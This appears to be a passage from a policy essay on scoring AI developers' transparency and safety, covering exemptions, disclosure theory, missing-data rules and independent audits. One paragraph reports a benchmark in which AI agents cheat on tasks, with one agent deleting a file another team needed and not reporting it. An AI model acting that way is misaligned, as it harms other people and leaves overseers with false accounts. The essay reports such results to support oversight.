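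### What makes a reason checkable?

| Scheme | Reason required | Limits on valid grounds | Who can read the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | One or two sentences, even for "N/A" | None in general, though guidelines define "N/A" for each question | Reviewers, and the public for accepted papers |
| ACL Rolling Review checklist | None for "N/A" | None | Nobody, as there is none |
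| ISO/IEC 42001 | A justification for each excluded control | Examples, but no fixed list | The auditor, and others if the company publishes it |
| SB 53, changes to a framework | A justification for the revision | None | The public |
| SB 53, redactions | A description and a justification | A fixed list | The public, as far as secrecy allows |
| STREAM, no human comparison | An explanation with supporting details | Two expected kinds | Readers of the developer's report |

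No scheme in the table has been shown to reduce false exemptions, but their weaknesses suggest that a better rule for AI scores would start with a closed list of valid grounds. For an index like the FMTI, these might be that the practice did not take place or that the model lacks the relevant feature. "We do not have the information" should be a separate answer, because the item still applies. An unusual developer may have a good reason that is not on the list, so the scorer would need to judge such cases individually.

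The developer should also justify the exemption with a factual claim that evidence could disprove. If it declares an item about the treatment of data workers inapplicable, for example, "Not relevant to our model" gives a reader nothing to investigate. "Nobody outside our staff wrote, labelled or rated data for this model" is much better, because a contractor's invoice or a single worker's account could refute it.

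People can challenge a false exemption only if they can see it, and those who know the facts are often workers, suppliers and competitors. The scorer should therefore publish the exemptions beside the score. If the published result is "40 of 80 items satisfied, 20 declared inapplicable" rather than just "50%", readers know to ask about the 20. Some details will have to stay secret. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

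The case for naming a responsible person is weaker. Conference papers name every author, yet hundreds of explanations at EMNLP 2025 were blank. One person who signs for a particular claim may take more care than co-authors who each assume someone else has checked, and the scorer would know whom to ask. But an employee can sign in good faith without knowing that a contractor hired data workers. The signature would be better evidence if the employee also had to say how they checked, for example by asking the purchasing department.

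### The cost to small developers

Justifying exemptions takes time, and this may burden honest small developers most. They often have more valid exemptions, because they offer fewer products and hire fewer contractors, and they have fewer staff to write the justifications. A developer that has 20 valid exemptions and spends 15 minutes on each needs five hours. That is manageable once a year for one index, but finding the evidence could take much longer, and a developer may have to answer several indexes and many customers.

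Scorers can reduce the work of justifying exemptions by asking for each fact once. A developer that used no outside data workers could say so in one statement and link it to every item it affects. This would also show readers how many points depend on that statement. A fixed list of accepted grounds helps too, since choosing a ground and adding one fact is quicker than writing an argument.

Rules can also be less strict for smaller companies. SB 53 requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to justify changes to a framework. McCaslin and colleagues let developers of less advanced models compare their results with those of a stronger model instead of recruiting experts. They warn that this could hide a growing danger, because the comparison models will keep improving too. A small developer's model can be capable enough to cause harm, so it makes more sense to accept easier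 forms of evidence than to drop the requirement for a reason.

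## What happens if missing items are scored as failures or filled in by estimate?

A scorer who cannot check why developers left items blank can decide in advance how to score the blanks. If blanks score zero, developers gain nothing by leaving them, but those with truly inapplicable items are penalized unfairly. Filling in an estimate is fairer to those developers, but it lets any developer whose real answer would score below the estimate gain by leaving the item blank. The unfairness of zeros is easier to fix than this incentive, mainly by letting raters decide which items apply to each developer.

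### If readers assumed the worst

In theory, readers could remove the incentive to withhold information without any scoring rule. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can be vague but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even with no competitors.

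*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Lecture notes by Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the reasoning with students' grade averages. Suppose the averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 does better by revealing their grades. The rest then average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals theirs too, and this continues until no one gains by staying silent.

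These results depend on strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers can check any claim for free, which is possible for a count of apples but not for a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. They also know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman may report the most favourable ones. A fixed list of 100 indicators comes close to meeting Milgrom's condition because readers can see every blank, but they have no such list to compare with a safety report in which the developer chooses the tests.

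### Why silence survives

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not help a competitor. One explanation, as Smith presents it, is that some managers have nothing to report and no way to prove it. Readers cannot distinguish them from managers with bad news, so they give every silent firm some benefit of the doubt.

Let p be the share of firms with nothing to report, μ the average result, a the lowest possible result and F(t) the share of results below t. Firms that have a result stay silent if it falls below a threshold T, which satisfies

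p(μ − T) = (1 − p) ∫ₐᵀ F(t) dt

If results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers withhold results below a threshold of T = 100√p/(1 + √p), where p is the share of developers that never ran the test. Suppose 25 of 100 developers never ran a certain safety test and 75 did. The threshold is then 33.3, so the 25 developers with the worst results withhold them. Those results average 16.7. A reader would expect the 25 untested developers to average 50 if they were tested. The reader's best estimate for any of the 50 developers without a published result is therefore 33.3, which is higher than every withheld result.

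Even if only 1% of developers had nothing to report, those with results below 9.1 would still stay silent, because outsiders couldn't tell the two groups apart. Developers can hide poor results far more easily when many of a rubric's items may or may not apply, depending on facts that only the developer knows, than when outsiders can see which items apply.

Developers can also stay silent because disclosure would harm them, for instance by helping competitors. In Smith's version of this model, with results again spread evenly from 0 to 100, a harm equivalent to 10 points keeps everyone below 20 silent. Developers with good results disclose despite the harm, so even a genuine trade secret is more likely to stay hidden when the result is poor. This assumes that disclosure harms every developer equally. A developer with an unusually valuable method has more to lose and may keep quiet about good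 practice.

Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggests one sign that managers have withheld information. If investors discover bad news on their own, and managers respond with information showing that matters are less bad than feared, the managers probably had that information all along. A scorer could apply the same reasoning to a developer that left a test blank and then produced a result soon after outsiders published a worse one.

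### Are real readers sceptical enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it before another player acted. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and on average those expectations were accurate.

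Without repeated feedback, many players who received no information were not sceptical enough about what was missing. Regulators and journalists may be warier than the players, but they also get little feedback. An index usually appears once or twice a year, and a blank in one edition often stays blank in the next, so readers seldom learn what was left out. A scoring rule that treats blanks sceptically does not rely on readers to do so.

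### A rule under which hiding never helps

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, give a precise definition of such a rule. Let x be a full report and x′ the same report with some parts removed. A rule f is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

for every such pair, so that a full report never scores below a shortened version of itself. Their rules make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit a student, but the same condition works for a score out of 100.

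In their example, a college considers two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Each score is either high or low, and applicants need to submit only one. Based on past records, the college would like to accept everyone with a high SAT score, and also those who took only the ACT and scored high. It would like to reject applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. But those applicants can leave out the SAT, and the college then can't tell them from people who never took it, so it has to accept both groups or reject both. Rejecting both causes fewer mistakes here, so the best truthful rule accepts only applicants who report a high SAT score, and turns away those who did well on the ACT and never took the SAT.

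The college faces this dilemma only because some applicants really have taken just one test. If everyone had taken both, it could reject anyone who left out a score.

A weighted total is truthful if no item can earn less than zero, no weight is negative, the denominator is fixed and a blank counts as zero. With the weights w and item scores x used earlier, hiding item i then changes the score by

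−100 × wᵢxᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

which can never be positive. The condition fails if an item counts against the developer, such as the number of serious incidents in a year, because hiding it would remove the penalty. Krishnaswamy and colleagues solve this by reversing the scale. If ten incidents is the most that the rubric counts, the developer could earn 10 minus the number of incidents. Three incidents then earn 7 points, and silence earns none.

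Scoring missing items as zero meets these conditions. Excluding them does not, because a "not applicable" answer then shrinks the denominator, and neither does giving them full credit, because the answer then earns a point.

### What a truthful rule costs

A truthful rule ignores some useful information, so it may be less accurate when everyone is honest. Krishnaswamy and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on four sets of credit applications. They balanced each set so that guessing would be right about half the time, then deleted a fifth of the values at random to represent genuine gaps. In some runs, simulated applicants also hid whatever would hurt their chances.

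The table compares two versions of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. One replaces each missing value with the average or most common value, while the other counts it as zero and allows no negative weights.

| Applications from | Gaps filled in, applicants honest | Gaps filled in, applicants hiding | No negative weights, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% correct | 72.3% | 80.5% |
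| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants were honest, the truthful version lost 0.4 to 3 percentage points. When they hid information, it did 8 to 27 points better, and in two countries the version that filled in gaps did no better than guessing.

These figures come from runs where the researchers first sorted numerical values into bands. Without the bands, the truthful version's accuracy fell to 60.7% in Poland and 58.8% in Taiwan, so how much accuracy it loses depends heavily on how the scorer defines the items. The simulated applicants also knew the rule perfectly, which real ones may not. AI developers are closer to the simulated applicants than most, because the FMTI publishes its scoring notes and gives companies sample answers.

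Filling in missing values gives applicants a reason to hide information when the estimate is better than their real value. In a test with just four pieces of information per applicant, accuracy in Australia fell only from 79.6% to 79.1%. The values filled in there counted against applicants, so they generally had no reason to hide anything.

### Hiding is not lying

Applicants in this model can delete information but cannot change it, and Grossman and Milgrom also rule out lying. A truthful scoring rule therefore does not protect against a developer that falsely answers "yes", or one that earns FMTI points by falsely stating that it used no outside data workers.

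Scoring missing items as zero may encourage false or empty claims. A developer that truthfully says an item is inapplicable gets no points, so it has a reason to find something to report. For example, it could publish a policy on the treatment of data workers although it has no data workers.

### Five methods from clinical trials

Trial statisticians have several ways to handle patients who drop out, and each has a counterpart in scoring a rubric. Suppose developer Q satisfies 40 of 100 items, fails 40 and leaves 20 blank. Suppose also that it actually fails all 20 blank items, so the correct score is 40.

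| Method in trials | Counterpart in a rubric | Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count dropouts as failures | Give every blank zero | 40 |
| Fill in the average | Give each blank the average among developers that answered, here 0.6 | 52 |
| Multiple imputation | Predict each blank many times from other answers, here with a 55% chance of a pass | About 51, with a likely range of 47 to 55 |
| Borrow from a reference group | Give each blank the pass rate of a chosen comparison group, here 25% | 45 |
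| Tipping-point test | Ask how many blanks must be passes to change the ranking | No score |

### Counting dropouts as failures

Jackson, White and colleagues (2014) estimate informally in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* that about 80% of reports on quit-smoking trials count people with no final answer as smokers. Some evidence supports this practice. In one hospital trial, researchers telephoned participants who had missed appointments and found that all of them had gone back to smoking.

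Counting missing people as smokers can make a treatment look more effective, although many researchers regard the assumption as cautious. It can only lower the success rate in each group, but it can increase the difference between the groups, which is what a trial measures. Jackson and colleagues reanalysed a trial with 489 participants in which 28% of the control group and 18% of the treatment group had no final answer. The odds ratio for smoking, where a value below 1 favours the treatment, was 0.71 when they ignored the missing people and 0.62 when they counted them all as smokers. The treatment looked better under the second method because the control group had lost more people. Neither result was statistically significant, and the researchers call their own grouping of participants dubious, so the example illustrates the method's effect but is weak evidence about the treatment.

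Side effects can produce the same error. *Imputation strategies when a continuous outcome is to be dichotomized* (Floden and Bell, 2019) describes a cancer drug that is easier to tolerate than its comparator. More patients stop taking the comparator and are counted as failures, which exaggerates the measured difference between the drugs. In one set of the paper's simulated trials, with 30% of results missing, the error from counting dropouts as failures ranged from a 36.7% underestimate of the difference between treatments to an 8.5% overestimate.

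Scoring blanks as zero never gives a developer credit for a missing item, but it can exaggerate the developer's lead over a competitor that leaves more items blank. Suppose two developers each satisfy half of the items on a 100-item index, including half of those they leave blank. The one with 18 blanks scores 41 and the one with 28 scores 36. This is the right result for a disclosure index, but a reader comparing the companies' safety would see a five-point lead even though both satisfy the same number of items.

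### Filling in the average

The simplest estimate for a blank is the developer's own average on the items it answered. Filling the blank this way leaves the average unchanged, which has the same effect as excluding the item, so a developer can raise its score by not answering items on which it would score below its average.

Filling in a missing item with other developers' average score changes who gains from not answering. If developers that answer an item average 0.6 on it, one that would earn 0.2 gains 0.4 by not answering, while one that would earn 0.9 loses 0.3. Below-average developers therefore have the most reason not to answer, and the filled-in scores can make them hard to distinguish from better competitors.

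The problem can also grow from one edition to the next. Suppose six of ten developers pass an item and four fail, and the scorer announces that a blank will earn the average of the published answers, 0.6. The four that would fail now leave the item blank. Only passes remain, so the average rises to 1, and a blank earns the full point in the next edition. Grossman's sceptical buyers make it harder to stay silent, but this rule increases the reward for doing so. Freezing the average at 0.6 would stop the rise, but each of the four developers would still gain 0.6 by leaving the item blank.

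### Multiple imputation

A single filled-in value looks as certain as a real one. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in each gap many times. Floden and Bell describe three stages. First, a statistical model predicts the missing values from the available ones, and random draws from those predictions produce perhaps 30 complete datasets. Researchers then analyse each dataset separately. Finally, they combine the results, and the variation between datasets adds to the stated uncertainty.

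In Floden and Bell's simulations, counting dropouts as failures was off by up to 36.7%, while multiple imputation was never off by more than 7.3%. But the data were missing at random in every scenario, so the recorded data could explain why values were missing. *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout* explains that multiple imputation is unbiased when data are missing at random or missing completely at random. Neither condition holds when a developer leaves an item blank because it knows the answer is bad.

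If the model gives each of Q's 20 blanks a 55% chance of being a pass, and the items are independent, Q's total will average 51 and fall between about 47 and 55 in most of the completed datasets. Q's true score of 40 is well outside that range because the method accounts for chance but not for Q's choice of what to withhold.

Developers could also game the predictions by fully answering the easy items about documentation and leaving out the risk tests, for which the model would then predict good answers. There is also little data to build a model from. In Floden and Bell's simulations, several measurements of the same symptom, correlated at about 0.7 within each patient, helped to predict the missing one. The 2025 FMTI has 13 companies and 100 indicators on very different subjects, and knowing a company's energy use does little to predict how it pays data workers.

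### Borrowing from a reference group

Researchers often doubt that patients who stop taking a drug keep doing as well as those who continue. They can instead assume that these patients fare like a reference group, usually the placebo group. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes a version called "jump to reference". If a patient stops taking a new painkiller because of side effects, the researchers fill in later pain scores as if the patient had started to fare like similar patients on placebo. If the patient stops for a reason unrelated to the treatment, they assume that the data are missing at random.

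Reference-based imputation is more pessimistic than filling in the treated group's average, but the choice of reference must be justified separately. White, Joseph and Best (2019) note in *A causal modelling framework for reference-based imputation and tipping point analysis* that researchers had been using such methods without a formal justification, and they propose a model that states the underlying assumption explicitly.

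For a rubric, a natural reference group would be developers that left an item blank and whose real answer an investigator later found. If a quarter of them had passed, each new blank would earn 0.25 points. This estimate would have a better basis than the average score of developers that chose to answer, but a developer that would fail the item would still gain a quarter of a point by leaving it blank. Developers would also have an incentive to argue that they belong in a group with a higher pass rate.

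Scoring blanks differently according to the reason given would create another way for developers to inflate their scores. If blanks attributed to a confidentiality contract received a higher estimate than unexplained ones, developers would have a reason to blame contracts. Patients who leave a clinical trial don't have this incentive, because they gain nothing from giving one reason instead of another.

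### The tipping-point test

Researchers can also test how bad the missing values would have to be to change the conclusion. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes such a tipping-point analysis for the evoke and evoke+ trials. Researchers fill in the missing values by multiple imputation, then add larger and larger penalties to them until the trial's main conclusion changes. They vary the penalties separately for each group because patients may leave the two groups for different reasons.

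Readers can then judge whether the penalty at that point is believable. When Jackson and colleagues reanalysed the quit-smoking trial, they found no significant treatment effect if they ignored the missing people. The effect became significant, with a ratio of 0.48, when they assumed that everyone missing from the control group smoked and that those missing from the treatment group were like the people who answered. The reverse assumption gave a ratio of 0.93. Assuming that missing people in both groups had twice the odds of smoking gave 0.68, which was again not significant. Jackson and colleagues conclude that only quite extreme assumptions matter in this trial.

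The same test works for rankings. Suppose developer P satisfies 48 items and leaves none blank, while Q satisfies 40 of the 80 items it answered and leaves 20 blank. Q belongs ahead of P only if it passes at least nine of the blank items, or 45%, compared with its 50% pass rate on the items it answered. Nine passes will seem implausible to someone who thinks developers leave items blank to hide failures, but perhaps not to someone who thinks Q is just secretive.

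If P also has blanks, the comparison depends on how many passes the blanks would add for both P and Q. If P has 44 passes and eight blanks, Q leads only if its blanks would add at least five more passes than P's would.

The test does not put a value in any blank, so a developer cannot earn points directly by leaving items unanswered. But it can still make a clear loss inconclusive. If Q had answered all 20 items honestly, it would have lost to P by 40 to 48. A scorer should therefore state how many hidden passes it would consider plausible before collecting the answers. Otherwise, companies will argue over that number once they can see who benefits.

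### The cost to developers with inapplicable items

Scoring missing items as zero penalises developers for items that truly don't apply to them. If two developers each satisfy 90% of the items that apply to them, a developer with 100 applicable items scores 90, while one with 80 scores 72.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people who have more missing data, and compare these people to immigrants who cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider this partly inevitable, because if applicants could succeed without providing any information, everyone could succeed by hiding all of it. This argument holds when nobody can tell a genuine gap from a hidden answer, but outsiders can tell the difference for many items in an AI rubric.

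### Let raters decide what applies

Raters can often check for themselves whether an item is relevant, for example by seeing whether a developer offers a chatbot, lets people download its model's weights or sells a model that produces images. If raters use such facts to fix the list of relevant items before developers answer, they can exclude the inapplicable items and give zero for a blank on any of the others. Developers then can't raise their scores by withholding information, because nothing they leave out changes the denominator.

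Suppose five of Q's 20 blanks are truly inapplicable. If the raters can confirm all five, Q gets the correct score of 40/95, or 42.1. If they can confirm only three, Q scores 40/97, or 41.2, which is less than a point too low. Accepting all 20 claims would have raised Q's score to 50.

Some facts are visible only inside the company, such as whether a contractor hired people to label data. Raters could assume that items about such facts apply unless the developer provides evidence otherwise before scoring begins. A small company may struggle to prove that something never happened, so some unfairness would remain. Raters also make mistakes, so they should publish their list of applicable items early enough for developers to object.

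### Use separate lists for different models

If many items are irrelevant to the same kind of developer, a separate list is simpler than excluding them one by one. For instance, companies that release their models' weights cannot monitor everyone who runs the models, so their list could replace items about monitoring users with items about tests before release and instructions for safe use. This would address the reasonable part of Mistral's complaint that the AI Safety Index penalises open models.

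Developers should not choose which list of items they are scored on. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful yes-or-no rule amounts to a set of tests, each with its own list of required information. Applicants fail a test if they lack anything on its list, and they succeed overall if they pass at least one test. A scorer could therefore offer a long list and a short one without giving anyone a reason to hide information. But if every developer can use the short list, a developer loses nothing from a bad result on an item that appears only in the long one, whether or not it hides the result. To make those items count, raters have to assign the lists based on observable facts. For example, a company that offers both a hosted service and downloadable weights should answer the items for both.

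Separate lists also make totals harder to compare, since 70 on one list may be easier to earn than 70 on another. One solution is to rank all companies on a common core of items and add a separate score for each type of model. The AI Safety Index and the FMTI cover so few companies that some types would include only one or two, so ranking companies within those types would mean little.

### Publish a range

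The scorer can also publish the lowest and highest scores that fit the evidence, which for Q are 40 and 60. Once raters confirm that five items don't apply, the range narrows to 42.1 to 57.9 (40/95 to 55/95, as percentages). P scored 48 with no blanks, which is within that range, so the published evidence doesn't show which of the two is better.

*Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods* recommends that medical reviewers run every meta-analysis twice, once with patients' missing outcomes favouring one group as much as possible and once with them favouring the other. A scorer comparing two developers can likewise count all of one's blanks as passes and all of the other's as failures, then swap them. If the same developer leads both times, the blanks do not affect which one ranks higher.

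A range can still reward withholding results if readers focus on its midpoint. A developer with 40 passes, 60 failures and no blanks scores 40. If it hides one failure, its range becomes 40 to 41 and the midpoint rises to 40.5. The lower end stays at 40 because it counts missing items as failures. Since people in the experiment by Jin and colleagues were often too trusting about missing information, it is safest to rank developers by the lower end and print the upper end beside it. A developer that finds its lower end unfair can raise it by filling in the blanks.

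## What does outside verification add?

In outside verification, someone independent checks a developer's claims against evidence the developer did not select. A good scoring rule can stop developers from raising their scores by leaving questions unanswered, but only verification can catch false answers. For example, someone has to look at the payments to learn whether outside workers labelled a model's data. A check of this kind in American nursing homes found that staff had left 43% of serious falls out of their reports. Evaluators have begun similar work at AI companies, but the companies still control much of what evaluators can examine and publish.

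### How often must a scorer catch a false claim?

Suppose a false claim gains a developer g points if nobody catches it. If the scorer does catch it, which happens with probability p, the developer loses the gain and a further F points. On average, the false claim is worth

(1 − p)g − pF

This is negative, so lying does not pay, when

p > g/(g + F)

With a gain of 10 points and a penalty of 30, the scorer has to catch more than 25% of false claims.

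| Extra penalty for a 10-point false claim | Share of false claims the scorer must catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot deter |
| 10 | More than 50% |
| 30 | More than 25% |
| 90 | More than 10% |

If false claims carry no penalty, a developer that is caught just gets the score an honest answer would have earned. It therefore gains by making false claims if it expects some to go undetected. COMPare had this problem with medical journals, two of which rejected every correction letter it sent. However, a public finding that a company made a false claim may also put off customers or lead to a lawsuit, so the real penalty can exceed the points the scorer deducts.

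The probability p is the chance that the scorer checks an item multiplied by the chance that the check reveals the truth. If checks reveal only half of the false claims they cover, a scorer that needs to catch more than 25% of false claims must check more than half of the items. Checks can miss far more than half of the problems. In New York, state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in audits where the city had found one.

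A large penalty allows a scorer to check less often, but it also falls on an employee who did not know that a contractor had hired data workers. The scorer could waive the penalty for any error that a company corrects before it learns which items the scorer will check. That would give companies a reason to look for their own mistakes.

### Which items should the scorer check?

The simplest method is to draw items at random after the answers are in. If a developer makes A non-applicability claims, k of them are false, and the scorer checks s of them, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

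1 − C(A − k, s)/C(A, s)

where C(A, s) is the number of ways to choose s claims from A. This assumes that a check always reveals a false claim. With 20 claims and five checks, the chance is 25% if one claim is false, 60% if three are false and over 99.9% if 15 are. A handful of checks will almost certainly expose a developer that exempts itself wholesale, and the scorer can then examine the rest of its claims. A developer with a single false claim will escape three times out of four, so the scorer needs a penalty of more than three times the gain to deter it.

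The scorer can also check some items more often than others. With a fixed penalty of 30 points, deterring a false claim worth 2 points requires a detection rate of about 6%, while deterring one worth 30 points requires 50%. Claims that seem inconsistent with other evidence also deserve more attention. One example is IBM's statement that it acquired no new human-generated data, even though it lists Scale as a supplier.

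However, if the scorer checks only the riskiest items, developers will learn which ones it ignores and can make false claims about those without being caught. It is better to give every item some chance of being checked, and riskier items a higher chance.

### Nursing homes that report their own falls

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, gives each nursing home a rating of one to five stars. The rating combines 15 quality measures with staffing levels and inspection results. Homes used to report their own staffing figures, but since 2018 Medicare has taken them from payroll records, which are harder to inflate because they must match the wages a home pays. But the published rate of serious falls still comes from assessments that the homes' own staff fill in.

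The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked those assessments against hospital bills. It found that Medicare patients in nursing homes had 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, and that the homes had failed to report 18,369 of them (*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025).

| Group | Serious falls that homes did not report |
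|---|---|
| All homes | 43% |
| Homes with the lowest published fall rates (up to 2%) | Almost two-thirds |
| Homes with the highest published fall rates (5% or more) | About one-third |
| Five-star homes | 45% |
| One-star homes | 43% |
| Residents who stayed up to 100 days | 54% |
| Residents who stayed longer | 27% |

One large home in New York reported three of its 13 serious falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and it had five stars.

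Homes with low published fall rates were the worst at reporting falls. Part of this pattern is automatic, because every fall that a home leaves out lowers its published rate, so careless homes would end up at the low end even if nobody meant to deceive. Either way, a family choosing a home should know that a low rate may mean few falls or poor reporting.

HHS OIG did not investigate why homes failed to report falls, and its figures are mixed. For-profit homes failed to report 45% of serious falls and government-owned homes 33%, which fits a financial motive. But only long-stay residents' falls count towards the star rating, and homes reported those much more fully than short-stay residents' falls. If homes had mainly wanted to protect their ratings, they would more likely have reported long-stay residents' falls less fully. Another possible explanation is that, once the ambulance leaves,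 staff may sometimes not learn how badly a resident was hurt, although the rules tell them to update the assessment if they do.

State inspectors visit these homes about once a year and check the assessments of a sample of residents, among many other things. The inspector general's check was far more powerful because it covered every fall that appeared in the hospital bills, which hospitals write for a different purpose. It still missed falls that did not lead to a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* had already used the same method to show that agencies caring for patients at home failed to report over half of serious falls.

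The agency that runs Medicare now plans to use hospital bills when it calculates nursing homes' fall rates. Its expert panel split evenly between two versions. The narrower one would correct falls that a home reported as minor when the hospital diagnosed a major injury. The wider one would also add falls that the home never reported, so only it would remove the benefit of not reporting them. The agency has accepted the HHS inspector general's recommendations to improve the accuracy of homes' data, but the inspector general still lists them as unimplemented.

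### What can outsiders check at an AI company?

Outsiders can check some of an AI developer's claims by reading public material or testing its model. Other claims depend on records that only the company or its suppliers hold.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model's weights | The download page | Anyone |
| A revised safety framework keeps the earlier promises | Both versions of the text | Anyone, if both are public |
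| The model refuses dangerous requests | Tests of the released model | Anyone with access, if the terms of service allow it |
| Nobody outside the company labelled data for the model | Payments to contractors | An auditor with access to the accounts |
| A contract forbids disclosure | The contract | An auditor who agrees to keep it confidential |
| The company published all its risk results | A complete log of its tests | An auditor with internal access |

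Public material can sometimes disprove a claim in the lower half of the table, for instance if a contractor advertises its work on the model. It can rarely confirm one, because finding no sign online of data workers is weak evidence that there were none.

Even a published test result can be impossible to check from outside. Davies and Bearman point out that nobody can reproduce a developer's scores for monitoring a model's chain of thought without the raw text of that reasoning. Developers have reasons to keep this text private, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that their comparison of developers be repeated by evaluators with deeper access, working either inside the companies or at an independent verification organisation.

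### How well do AI agents search?

AI agents can speed up the part of this work that relies on public information. The agent used for the 2025 FMTI added information on 13 indicators per company but missed information that people had found on 8, so it could not replace them. Wan and colleagues still reviewed everything it retrieved by hand, and the edition took them a year.

Those two figures also suggest that both searches missed some information. Suppose the humans and the agent both found something on another 30 indicators. The agent then found 30 of the 38 that the humans found, or 79%. If it did equally well on the indicators that the humans missed, the 13 it found there are 79% of about 16.5, so both searches missed three or four. The real number could well be higher, because an obscure page is hard for both humans and the agent to find.

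Agents have improved a great deal since that edition. They could also compare a company's answers with its other documents, which might have exposed the conflict between BigCode's published pay rate and its report of no outside data labour. But even a better search cannot find records that a company has never published.

### Testing the model instead of asking the developer

Outsiders can answer some safety questions without the developer's help. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, publishes results from tests that its own researchers write and run. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, and it keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data.

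*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 computer environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

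A developer cannot avoid a result like Google's by leaving a question blank or declaring it inapplicable. It also cannot run the test many times and report only its best attempt, because Gray Swan does the testing and reporting.

The tracker also has gaps. It covers 54 models on resistance to requests for help with chemical weapons, but only 20 on cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so averaging each model's available results would not compare them fairly. Readers also have to trust Gray Swan's questions because they cannot see them. Tests of a model's behavior cannot show what its data workers earned or whether an unreleased version did worse.

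### Four levels of assurance

Verifying claims about a company's internal practices requires inside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes how independent auditors could do this at the companies with the most advanced models. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors at AAL-3 would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as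 a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

A company that wanted to deceive its auditors on a large scale might therefore succeed for now. But a scorer usually needs to answer a much narrower question, such as whether a contractor labelled data for one model. An auditor who can read the accounts and interview purchasing staff could often do so with reasonable confidence, without establishing that the whole company is safe.

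Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to much more than accounts, including the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors should also choose their own measures instead of confirming those the company prefers. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors already review companies' reasons for excluding safeguards, but an audit of this kind would test whether the safeguards work.

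To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise information that is too sensitive to share even with those auditors. The company's board and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, while the public would get a shorter or redacted one. For a score, the public version could be very short, because an auditor can state that a claim about data workers is true without publishing the invoices.

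An audit also goes out of date as models change. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. For instance, a confirmed "not applicable" on data labour should lapse when the developer trains a new model.

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026 to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

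METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Readers can see only part of the basis for this estimate because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

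That is a reasonable concern, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same. But the same reason could also be used to withhold embarrassing material, and readers cannot tell whether it was. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and it was free to state its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but as METR acknowledges, they have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

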